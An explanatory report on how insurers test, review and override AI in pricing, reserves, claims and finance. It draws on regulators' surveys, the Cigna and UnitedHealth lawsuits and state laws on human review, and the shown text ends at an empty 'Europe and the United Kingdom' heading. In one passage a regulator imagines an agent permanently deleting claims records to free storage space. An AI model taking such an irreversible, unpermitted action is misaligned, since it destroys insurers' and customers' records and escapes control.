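# Testing, human review and override of AI in claims and financial decisions

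## What AI does in pricing, reserving, claims and finance

Insurers and finance departments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help set prices, estimate what claims will cost, decide claims and prepare accounts. Mistakes in any of these tasks cost people money, for example when a customer pays too much or a company reports a profit it did not make. Companies therefore test AI before they use it, ask staff to review its output, and let some of those staff override it.

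A model is the mathematical core that turns inputs into outputs. A company has to control the whole AI system, which also includes the data, the prompts (the written instructions the model receives), the model's tools and permissions, and its place in the workflow. An insurer that uses a model to sort photographs of dented cars into folders has a very different AI system from one that connects the same model to its payments software.

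### The work itself

An insurer has to set a price, the premium, before it knows what a customer will cost. Actuaries estimate that cost, starting with past claims. Suppose an invented car insurer, Larkfield, covers 200,000 cars and expects 10,000 claims next year at an average of $4,200. Those claims would total $42 million, or $210 a car. If expenses and profit take 30% of every premium, the average premium has to be $300 ($210 ÷ 0.70).

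Few customers pay the average price, because actuaries estimate how cost varies with characteristics such as the driver's age, the area and the vehicle. They often use a generalized linear model (GLM), a statistical formula that, in its usual pricing form, multiplies a base price by one factor for each characteristic. With a base of $300, a factor of 1.6 for a young driver and a factor of 0.75 for a quiet rural area, the premium is $300 × 1.6 × 0.75 = $360. A typical use of AI is to work out those factors or to give each customer a risk score. Car and home insurers have reported both uses to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of US state insurance regulators, according to its overview *Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in April 2026.

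A reserve is money an insurer sets aside for claims that have happened but that it has not yet fully paid. If a claims handler expects an injury claim to cost $30,000 in total and Larkfield has already paid $8,000, the reserve for that claim is $22,000. Reserves are harder to set for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. Actuaries call these claims "incurred but not reported" (IBNR) and estimate them as a group, based on how claims from earlier years developed.

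Suppose that at the end of a year Larkfield has paid $21.6 million on that year's accidents and holds $12 million in reserves for individual cases, so the known claims come to $33.6 million. In earlier years, the claims known at this stage made up 80% of the eventual cost. Dividing $33.6 million by 0.80 gives $42 million, and the remaining $8.4 million becomes the IBNR reserve. In practice, that reserve also has to cover known claims that cost more than the handlers expected. The reserve is sensitive to the percentage used. At 78%, the eventual cost would be about $43.1 million, and Larkfield would have to add another $1.1 million to its reserves. AI typically predicts the final cost of each open claim, a use that insurers have also reported to the NAIC.

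Deciding a claim involves several smaller decisions. When a customer reports a crash, a handler checks that the policy was in force and covers the event, establishes what happened and who was at fault, looks for signs of fraud and values the damage. The insurer then pays, offers less than the customer asked for, or refuses. Afterwards it may try to recover the money from the other driver's insurer. AI can help with most of these steps. It is often used to estimate repair costs from the customer's photographs and records of past repairs.

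Finance teams work to a monthly deadline known as the close. They record the month's income and costs, including costs not yet billed, and check the company's ledger against bank statements and other outside records. They trace any differences, compare the results with the budget and the previous month, and explain in writing why the figures changed. A senior person then signs off the accounts. The reserve is one of an insurer's largest entries, and Larkfield's extra $1.1 million would reduce its profit before tax by the same amount. Whether that matters depends on materiality, the size above which an error would change a reader's view of the company's finances. Typical jobs for AI at the close are matching ledger entries with bank payments and drafting explanations of why a cost rose.

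### Support, augment, automate

The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* from the NAIC, the US insurance regulators' association, defines terms for how much of a decision an AI system takes over. The supplement is a draft set of questions for state examiners to put to insurers, and the NAIC planned to adopt it in late 2026. An AI system *supports* a decision if it gives information without suggesting anything, *augments* it if it recommends an answer to the person who decides, and *automates* it if it acts with no person involved.

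The same AI model may support, augment or automate a claims decision, depending on how its output is used. Given a photograph of a damaged bumper, a system supports the handler if it marks the broken parts and shows their list prices. It augments the handler's decision if it recommends paying $1,450. It automates the decision if it pays the customer $1,450 without anyone at Larkfield looking at the claim.

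The NAIC draft treats a system as having direct consumer impact only if it augments or automates, so the distinction between support and augment matters, but the two are easy to confuse. A fraud score of 92 out of 100, shown in red, is not formally a recommendation, but a handler with forty files to clear will probably treat it as one. An insurer can classify a system more accurately by looking at how staff use the output than by relying on the wording on the screen.

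### A score, a text or an action

A reviewer is a person who looks at an output and can accept it, change it, reject it or escalate it, which means passing the case to someone with more expertise or authority instead of deciding it. What the reviewer has to check depends on the type of AI. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a rating agency that specialises in insurers, described three types to US regulators in August 2026, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

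Predictive AI uses data to score, rank, classify or flag something, and insurers often use it in pricing and in sorting claims. A single score is hard for a reviewer to judge. If the system gives a driver a 7% chance of a claim this year and the driver crashes in March, the 7% may still have been right. The reviewer can check that the inputs are true of this driver, for instance that the car is not a delivery van, but can only tell whether 7% was a good estimate by looking at many drivers. If it was, about 70 of every 1,000 drivers with that score should make a claim.

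Generative AI creates new content, such as document summaries and draft letters, and extracts details from files. Imsirovic warned that its output can sound confident when it is wrong. A reviewer can check the text against its sources. If a system drafts the line "repair costs rose 8% because of the March storms" for Larkfield's monthly accounts, the reviewer can check the 8% against the ledger but needs the claims data to tell whether the storms contributed to the rise. Omissions take more work to find than inventions, because a reviewer who reads only the summary of a medical report cannot notice that it leaves out an earlier injury.

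Agentic AI works through a series of steps towards a goal, and can look things up, update records, route work or move a case forward. For each action, the reviewer has to check whether the system had permission to take it, what the log shows it did, and whether anyone can reverse it. Timing matters more than it does with text, because money has already left the account once a wrong payment is made, while a wrong summary does no harm until someone relies on it. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator at the same meeting, contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer, an error staff can correct, with an agent that permanently deletes an insurer's claims records to free storage space.

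Developers are building many more tools of this kind. Imsirovic cited a review of more than 177,000 agent tools that the UK's AI Security Institute carried out with the Bank of England. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures cover what developers have made available, and insurers may be using very little of it.

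One system can belong to all three types. An agent that handles small claims might score a claim for fraud, write to the customer and send the money, and someone would then have to check the score, the letter and the payment. The NAIC minutes also record that a system's type does not determine how much is at stake. For example, a predictive model that sets the price of every policy can do far more damage than an agent that corrects postal addresses.

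### How many firms use it

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have all surveyed AI use, but each measured something different. The NAIC surveyed one line of insurance at a time. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) asked about generative AI and published the answers in February (EIOPA, 2026). The newest survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It covers banks and investment firms as well as insurers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the survey's main figures.

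| Who answered | Published | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car insurers (NAIC) | December 2022 | 193 | 88% use AI, plan to, or plan to explore it |
| US home insurers (NAIC) | August 2023 | 194 | 70%, same question |
| US life insurers (NAIC) | December 2023 | 161 | 58%, same question |
| US health insurers (NAIC) | May 2025 | 93 | 92%, same question |
| European insurers (EIOPA) | February 2026 | 347, in 25 countries | Nearly two-thirds use generative AI |
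| UK financial firms (DIGIT) | October 2026 | 196 | 86% use AI |
| UK financial firms, full questionnaire (DIGIT) | October 2026 | 105 | 80% have AI agents; 2% have broadly autonomous ones |

The American percentages overstate actual use because they include companies that only plan to explore AI. Three of the four are also about three years old or more. The health figure is not comparable with those for car and home insurance because the health survey deliberately counted GLMs as AI and the two earlier surveys did not (NAIC, 2025).

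EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) found that most European insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), adds that a further 23% plan to adopt generative AI within three years. Of the uses insurers named, 64% are internal, such as document analysis and data extraction, and 36% are customer-facing.

The UK figure of 80% for agents includes limited uses such as decision support, which 80% also reported, so all of those firms could be using agents this way. Some 46% had systems that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. This fits Imsirovic's impression that agentic AI at insurers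 is mostly in early pilots.

The best figure for UK insurers alone comes from the older 2024 survey, in which 95% of insurers used AI, compared with 75% of all 118 firms, Tech Monitor reported. Use in finance departments is harder to estimate. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) states that operations and IT made up about 31% of the AI systems that UK firms reported in 2026 and no other area more than 11%, so finance work is unlikely to be a large part of the total. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, while almost half the firms had ten systems or fewer.

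### Four jobs called "human in the loop"

When Imsirovic asks insurers how they govern AI, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. He told the NAIC working group that he mostly hears this in conversation and has seen little documentation of it. "Human in the loop" can refer to any of four jobs, usually done by different people at different times.

A validator, a competent person who did not build the AI system, is responsible for testing it before anyone relies on it. At Larkfield, the validator might run the photograph tool on 2,000 settled claims and compare its estimates with the actual repair costs.

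The system owner, the named business manager responsible for the system's use and results, then reviews the test and approves the release if the error rate is tolerable for this particular use. The approval covers only the set-up that the validator tested. Imsirovic gave an example from the AI Security Institute, which raised the computing budget of some AI models from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) in simulated cyberattacks. Performance improved by 59% without retraining. An insurer could likewise keep the same model and change its behaviour considerably by giving it more time, better tools or wider permissions. Careful companies agree in advance on retest triggers, the changes that require a new test, and a vendor's update is an obvious candidate.

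In the most familiar form of human review, a reviewer sees one recommendation and either lets it stand or overrides it, which means replacing it with a different decision. Suppose Larkfield's system recommends a payment on all 10,000 claims and 5% of the recommendations, 500 of them, are wrong. If the reviewers' catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that they correct) is 60%, they correct 300 and miss 200. With a false-override rate of 1%, they also wrongly change 95 of the 9,500 correct recommendations. Testing can reduce the number of errors that reach the reviewers. If the validator's findings lead the developers to cut the error rate to 2% before launch, reviewers with the same catch rate miss only 80 errors.

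The remaining job is to watch results over time. Accuracy can decline because the world or the data has changed, which practitioners call drift. If garages raise their prices by 10% and Larkfield's tool still uses last year's, every estimate will be a little low but look plausible. A reviewer who sees one claim at a time may approve them all, but someone who compares a month of estimates with a month of repair bills will quickly see the gap.

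The UK survey suggests that firms are better at writing AI policies than at monitoring and reviewing their systems. According to DIGIT, 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. Testing is also weak for systems bought from outside. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves.

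An insurer that says it has a human in the loop should therefore be able to say which of these jobs the human does and show some evidence of it. For the validator and the system owner, the evidence would be the test results and the approval. For whoever monitors the results, it would be a record of what the company did when monitoring found a problem. For reviewers, Imsirovic suggested asking for a case in which a person challenged the result, changed it or stopped the process.

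## The failures that testing and review are meant to catch

The validator, the system owner, the reviewer and the person who watches results over time each tend to catch different mistakes. The table sorts failures by the control most likely to catch them, with examples from Larkfield.

| Failure | Example at Larkfield | Control most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in one case | The system prices an old dent as new damage | A reviewer who opens the file |
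| Same error across thousands of cases | The system assumes garages charge $62 an hour when they charge $68 | Testing before launch, monitoring afterwards |
| Use outside the intended purpose | Staff refuse claims because of a score designed to decide which cars to inspect first | The system owner |
| Drift, or a vendor update that nobody announced | The vendor replaces the model overnight and the estimates change | A retest |
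| Unfair treatment of a group | The system sends more claims from one district to fraud investigators than similar claims from another | Tests on totals, group by group |
| Invented facts in a summary | A summary states that a driver admitted speeding, but the driver's statement does not mention speed | A check against the source |
| Wrong action by an agent | An agent pays the same garage twice | Limits on permissions, and a way to reverse the action |

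The wrong labour rate, like last year's garage prices, would probably get past every reviewer. If an average repair takes ten hours, each estimate is $60 too low, and few handlers would query $60 on a $4,200 claim. Over 10,000 claims, the shortfall is $600,000. Reviewers who catch 60% of ordinary mistakes may catch none of these, because the error is hard to spot for the same reason in every file. Errors of this kind can be very expensive. The property company Zillow closed its home-buying business in 2021 after overpaying for houses.

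Reviewers also can't detect unfair treatment from a single file. Suppose Larkfield's system handles 2,000 claims from each of two districts and sends 9% of one district's claims (180) and 6% of the other's (120) to fraud investigators. Each of the 180 files will contain some plausible reason for suspicion, and nobody can pick out the 60 extra ones. The difference in totals is only a reason to look further, since the claims from the two districts may differ in ways that justify it.

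An AI system can be misused even when its output contains no error. For example, a fraud score of 92 may be enough reason to inspect a car but not to refuse a claim. The system owner is responsible for spotting this misuse because it requires knowing both what the validator tested the score for and what staff now do with it.

Vendor updates and drift require different retests. To detect an update, Larkfield can run the same hundred old claims through the system every week, because the estimates should stay roughly the same unless the system has changed. That test misses drift, in which garages' prices change but the system doesn't. To detect drift, Larkfield needs to compare the system's estimates for recent claims with the known repair costs.

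Reviewers are the main control for only two of the seven failures, single wrong answers and invented facts. To catch either, they need the underlying documents and enough time to read them. Cigna, an American health insurer, is in court over whether its reviewers had the documents or the time.

### PxDx: sign-off without the file

Cigna has used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check bills for tests and treatments. Cigna describes the process in Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by lawyers for both sides. PxDx compares the procedure on a bill with the diagnosis codes that Cigna's coverage policy accepts for it. Cigna says it designed the process to speed up approval when the two match. When they do not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer and can sign off on the denial.

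That doctor was the human check, but reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, found that the check involved very little review. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described doctors who rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told them. Citing documents, they reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* repeated these figures. At that pace, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each.

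Cigna calls the article misleading and inflammatory, and says the evidence will show that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A spokesperson said the company's process for denying claims "is not powered by AI", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. Cigna may well be right about the AI, since a computer can match two lists of codes without machine learning. The reviewer faces the same risk either way, because a doctor is signing off an answer that a computer has already reached.

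The number of seconds doctors spent on each claim matters less than what they could see. Cigna lists the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information that came with the claim, but does not mention the patient's medical record. If a clinic had typed the wrong code, or if a family history of cancer appeared only in the notes, the medical director could not have known, however long the review lasted. Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a denial if someone appealed and supplied the missing information. In effect, this makes appeals part of the control and relies on patients to catch errors, though they may not know that the code was wrong.

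Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that its policies promised a decision by a medical director but that the PxDx algorithm had decided instead. Cigna replied that the process kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

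The ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked, because Cigna had asked the court to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The judge did dismiss the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. On Cigna's evidence, the judge also found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. Cigna's medical officer had testified that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter, and the three had no such letters. An insurer could not use this defense without a record of which system handled each claim.

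The order also leaves open what a real review requires beyond pressing a button. Several US states have since passed laws on AI in health insurance, but law professor Daniel Schwarcz told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he has seen requires a human sign-off without specifying what that means.

The case was still some way from trial in late 2026. By August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026), another filing by lawyers for both sides. The lawyers proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The last briefs on certification would follow in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

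### nH Predict: a reviewer with little room to disagree

Reviewers who have the whole file may still let a wrong answer stand if they expect trouble for changing it. This is one of the concerns about nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. The tool is used in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's Medicare cover. When a patient leaves hospital and needs rehabilitation or nursing (post-acute care), nH Predict compares the patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care they will need.

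The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. The family paid for nearly a year of further care, until Lokken died. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive, now campaigns against the industry's practices, and much of his article relies on earlier reporting by the health news site STAT.

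According to that reporting, naviHealth set a target in 2023 for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict had projected, and those who missed it risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers averaged the results over many patients, anyone who lengthened one stay would have had to shorten another. Staff under such a target would rarely override the tool, whether or not it was accurate. More training for reviewers would not fix this, because the problem lies with whoever set the target.

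When the lawsuit began in November 2023, UnitedHealth said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and only serves as a guide to the care a patient may need. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies almost every allegation, but admits that Lokken's medical records show the fractures and that it did not cover the care that followed the denial. If nH Predict was only a guide, it supported decisions, in the terms of the NAIC draft. A 1% target would have made its output much closer to a recommendation, or even a decision.

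The lawsuit is now mostly about what UnitedHealth promised its members. Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* that in February 2025 a judge allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed. Federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims, and the remaining ones concern the terms of the plan documents, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The patients' lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members paid premiums for a claims review that UnitedHealth had promised, but the company substituted nH Predict, making the insurance worth less than they paid for it.

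In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether it had designed nH Predict to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Those records could settle much of the dispute about who actually made the decisions, but no court has yet ruled on that question or found that nH Predict was inaccurate.

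The timetable has moved several times. In May, magistrate judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In September, Elkins let UnitedHealth add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, under which customers generally cannot sue over a price that a regulator has approved. *Minute Entry* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) records that Elkins also moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for other steps, so the 31 December deadline may have moved too. Potter writes that Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

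### Problems that only the totals show

In an October 2024 report on Medicare Advantage denials, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations said that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care had risen from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* discusses this rise alongside the Lokken case.

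A trend like that is visible in the totals but not to a doctor who reviews one request at a time. UnitedHealthcare had the totals, so a lack of data cannot explain why the rise continued. Perhaps nobody treated it as a warning, since a rising denial rate can look like success to a manager responsible for costs.

The figures do not show that the extra denials were wrong, or that software caused them. Many insurers relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, so the 2020 rate may have been unusually low. UnitedHealth replied that the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored Medicare's own criteria, which call for closer scrutiny of post-acute care. A sudden doubling is still a good reason to have someone decide a sample of the files again.

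An older case from car insurance shows how an error can enter before any reviewer sees a claim. Allstate, a large US insurer, used a program named Colossus to suggest what injury claims were worth. Insurers "tune" such software to match their own past settlements for similar injuries, so the choice of settlements affects every later suggestion.

Suppose Larkfield tunes a similar program on 200 past settlements that average $20,000, or $4 million in total. Someone removes the 20 largest, which average $65,000, as unusual. The other 180 total $2.7 million, an average of $15,000, so the program's suggestions could fall by about a quarter. A handler who checks a new claim against the program's range will find nothing wrong, because the range itself is too low. A validator could find the problem by asking which settlements Larkfield left out, and why.

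In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to end an investigation of Colossus by a group of state insurance regulators. The regulators criticised Allstate for tuning the software unevenly across its regions and overseeing it weakly. The settlement did not establish that Allstate had underpaid anyone. Allstate agreed to choose claims for tuning by a uniform method and to tell claimants that it might use the software.

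Lawyers for policyholders still look for this kind of evidence. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, attorneys at Cohen Ziffer recommend asking insurers for the data they used to train their AI. They argue that software designed to optimise payouts may strengthen a claim that an insurer acted in bad faith. An insurer should therefore expect to explain how a claims system is tuned as well as its individual decisions.

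### Why appeals do not give an error rate

The best-known number in the Lokken case is a "90% error rate". InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reported that the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth knew about this rate. UnitedHealth denies the allegation. Potter explains that the 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

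A 0.2% appeal rate and a 90% success rate on appeal are almost no help in estimating how often the tool was wrong. Of every 100,000 denials, 200 would be appealed and 180 of those appeals would succeed. Nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials, so the error rate among all denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if those were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

The national figures are more informative. Potter writes that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization (approval before treatment) in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so roughly 10% of all denials were overturned. Even if every successful appeal corrected a mistake, the true share of wrong denials could still be anywhere from about 10% to about 98%.

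Unappealed cases probably differ from appealed ones, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Suppose Larkfield refuses 1,000 claims and 100 of the refusals are wrong. Customers appeal 30 of the 100 wrong refusals and nine of the other 900. Larkfield reverses 28 of the 30 and one of the nine. The reversal rate among appealed refusals is 29 out of 39, or 74%, while the error rate among all refusals is 10%.

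The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Some very ill patients with strong cases may lack the energy to appeal, while some people with weak cases may appeal because they have a determined lawyer. An insurer cannot tell which effect is larger without checking some of the cases that nobody appealed.

A reversal on appeal does not always mean that the original decision was wrong on the evidence available. The customer may have sent a document that was missing from the file, or the insurer may have conceded because a dispute would cost more than the claim. An unsuccessful appeal also does not prove that the refusal was right, particularly if the insurer hears the appeal itself. Customers do not appeal when an insurer pays them too much, so overpayments do not show up in appeals.

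Appeals are a weak safety net for the same reason. If only 12% of wrongly denied patients appeal, appeals can correct at most 12% of the wrong denials. This is a serious problem for any insurer that relies on appeals to supply information its reviewers could not see.

Reversed decisions are still worth studying. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 300,000 denials in 2023. A validator could trace a cluster of reversals for one treatment or reason code to a faulty rule. To estimate an error rate, though, Larkfield would have to draw a random sample from all its decisions, paid and refused, and ask an experienced handler to decide each claim again without seeing the system's answer.

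## Decisions the law reserves for a person

The judge in the Cigna case had to look at the terms of the patients' plans to determine whether a medical director had to make the decision. A growing number of laws require a human decision regardless of the plan's terms. Most apply only when a health insurer refuses to pay for care it considers medically unnecessary. A car insurer such as Larkfield has far fewer duties of this kind.

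### Refusing health care in the United States

Under *California SB 1120* (2024), which has applied since January 2025, AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where it applies, their medical history. When the insurer writes to the treating doctor to refuse care, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

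By mid-2026 more than a dozen states had rules on AI in coverage decisions, and seven of them had passed new laws that year, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026) from RISE, which runs conferences for health insurers. The rules vary a good deal. The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) lets algorithms approve requests for treatment but not refuse them without human review. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) doesn't mention AI but requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* allows AI to be used in decisions but requires a clinical peer (roughly, a clinician in a comparable field) to take part in the review before a denial goes out. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), by lawyers at Sheppard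 Mullin, describes the Iowa and Utah laws.

The table sets the main state laws beside the federal rule for Medicare Advantage and the European and British rules, which work differently.

| Decision | Place | Who must decide | What AI may do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing care as medically unnecessary | California, SB 1120 | Licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Assist, but not deny, delay or modify care | 1 January 2025 |
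| Same | Texas, SB 815 | A person; no automated system may decide "wholly or partly" | Administrative support and fraud detection | Plans issued or renewed from 1 January 2026 |
| Same, before treatment | Washington, SB 5395 | Licensed professional | Process and approve requests | 11 June 2026 |
| Same, before treatment | Iowa, HF 2635 | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Carry out the initial review | 1 July 2026 |
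| Same | Arizona, HB 2175 | Medical director, using independent medical judgment | Not mentioned | After 30 June 2026 |
| Same, before treatment | Utah, SB 319 | Reviewer using independent medical judgment | Assist, if the insurer discloses it | 1 January 2027 |
| Same | Georgia, SB 444 | Human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | Take part, but not supersede the peer | 1 January 2027 |
| Same | Colorado, HB 1139 | Qualified professional reviews before the denial goes out | Assist, with regular accuracy audits | 1 January 2027 |
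| Same | Medicare Advantage (federal) | Physician or other suitable health professional reviews | Assist, if it considers the individual patient | January 2024 |
| Any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | EU, GDPR Article 22 | A person, unless an exception applies | Decide alone under an exception, usually with a right to human intervention | 25 May 2018 |
| Credit scoring; life and health insurance pricing | EU, AI Act | Nobody for each case, but a trained person must oversee the system | Score and price | 2 December 2027, after a delay |
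| Any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A person, if the customer asks | Decide alone, with safeguards | 5 February 2026 |

Illinois and Indiana have extended the idea of human review from refusals to downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one on the bill. RISE reports that Illinois will require human review of every downcoding decision from January 2028. Indiana's law, which took effect in July 2026, bars insurers from downcoding on the basis of AI alone unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's record (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). It also prohibits doctors and hospitals from using AI to submit claims that no person has checked.

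Some states also collect figures on insurers' overall denials, which a person reviewing single cases cannot see. Washington's insurers will have to report the percentage of their denials made with the help of AI. Maryland's insurers report their denials every quarter, including whether they used AI, and the insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. A regulator with those figures might have questioned a doubling of denials like UnitedHealthcare's while it was happening.

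### Patients whom state law does not reach

State laws do not protect a large share of American patients. Many employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, exempts these self-insured plans from most state insurance law. Most workers with employer coverage are in such a plan, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF.

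ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but federal regulators have not explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. The US Department of Labor gave a hint when it accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk, without judging whether each patient needed the care. KFF reports that the case settled, with a fund to compensate patients, so no court ruled on the point.

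Under a federal rule specific to Medicare Advantage, insurers may use AI, but they must decide medical necessity on "the circumstances of each specific individual", and a health professional with suitable expertise must review a denial. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) quotes the rule and reports that in November 2024 the Medicare agency proposed also requiring insurers to provide services equitably, whether a human or an automated system was involved. The agency left that requirement out of the final rule for 2026 but said it might return to the subject. The government is also running a trial in traditional Medicare, in which technology companies use AI to help decide certain requests in six states.

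### Three wordings and a four-second denial

Suppose an AI system recommends that a health insurer refuse to cover a patient's back scan. The insurer's doctor sees the recommendation and a two-line summary, and confirms the refusal after four seconds without opening the patient's record. Whether this is lawful depends heavily on the rule's wording.

Nebraska and Iowa bar insurers from making AI the "sole basis" of a denial. The insurer could argue that the doctor's agreement was a second basis. The patient could reply that the doctor added nothing to the AI's recommendation, so it was still the only basis. The patient has the better argument, but would need to prove what the doctor did and did not read. The insurer holds that evidence, so it might even benefit from keeping poor records.

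A rule that only requires a qualified person to decide may do little better, because a doctor who denies a claim in four seconds can still be qualified. Georgia requires a clinical peer to participate in the review, but its act does not define how much participation is enough. California and Washington avoid much of this problem by listing what the professional has to consider. These lists do more to prevent four-second denials than the doctor's licence does, because a doctor who never opened a relevant medical history has not considered it, and an access log can show whether it was opened.

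Arizona and Utah require "independent medical judgment". A doctor who confirms a recommendation in four seconds has probably not exercised any, and Arizona's requirement to review each denial individually makes it hard to defend approving a batch of denials with one click. Judgment is difficult to prove or disprove when the doctor takes longer, because a doctor who agrees with the system after four minutes may have weighed the case properly or may have looked only for reasons to agree. Arizona does not list which documents the medical director must read. It forbids the director to "rely solely" on someone else's recommendation, so an insurer could argue that the director relied partly on experience.

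Legislators have moved between these wordings while drafting. An early version of Georgia's *S. B. 444* would have barred AI from being the sole basis of a denial and from superseding the clinical peer's judgment. The final act still protects the peer's judgment, but it requires a human review in place of the "sole basis" rule. Texas's *S.B. No. 815* also began with a "sole basis" rule. A committee version would have barred an automated system from even suggesting a denial. The final act bars such a system from making a denial "wholly or partly".

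The Texas compromise leaves it unclear whether the four-second denial is legal. If a doctor simply adopts the system's recommendation, the system has arguably made part of the decision. But legislators removed the ban on suggesting a denial, which implies that an insurer may use a system that does so. A cautious insurer in Texas would not show the doctor the system's recommendation.

A stricter Louisiana bill would have required reviewers to use independent judgment and a physician who had "personally reviewed the medical record" to sign each denial. The state's Senate withdrew the bill in May 2026. Oklahoma was considering a looser rule, which would require human review but not necessarily independent judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

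Summaries often blur the differences between these laws. The Kansas researchers say California's law bans AI as the "sole means" of denying care, but the word "sole" does not appear in the ban. An insurer that designed its process from that summary could break the law. An insurer that works in several states would do better to design for the strictest wording, by having a qualified person read the listed documents, reach their own view and record both steps.

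### Europe and the United Kingdom

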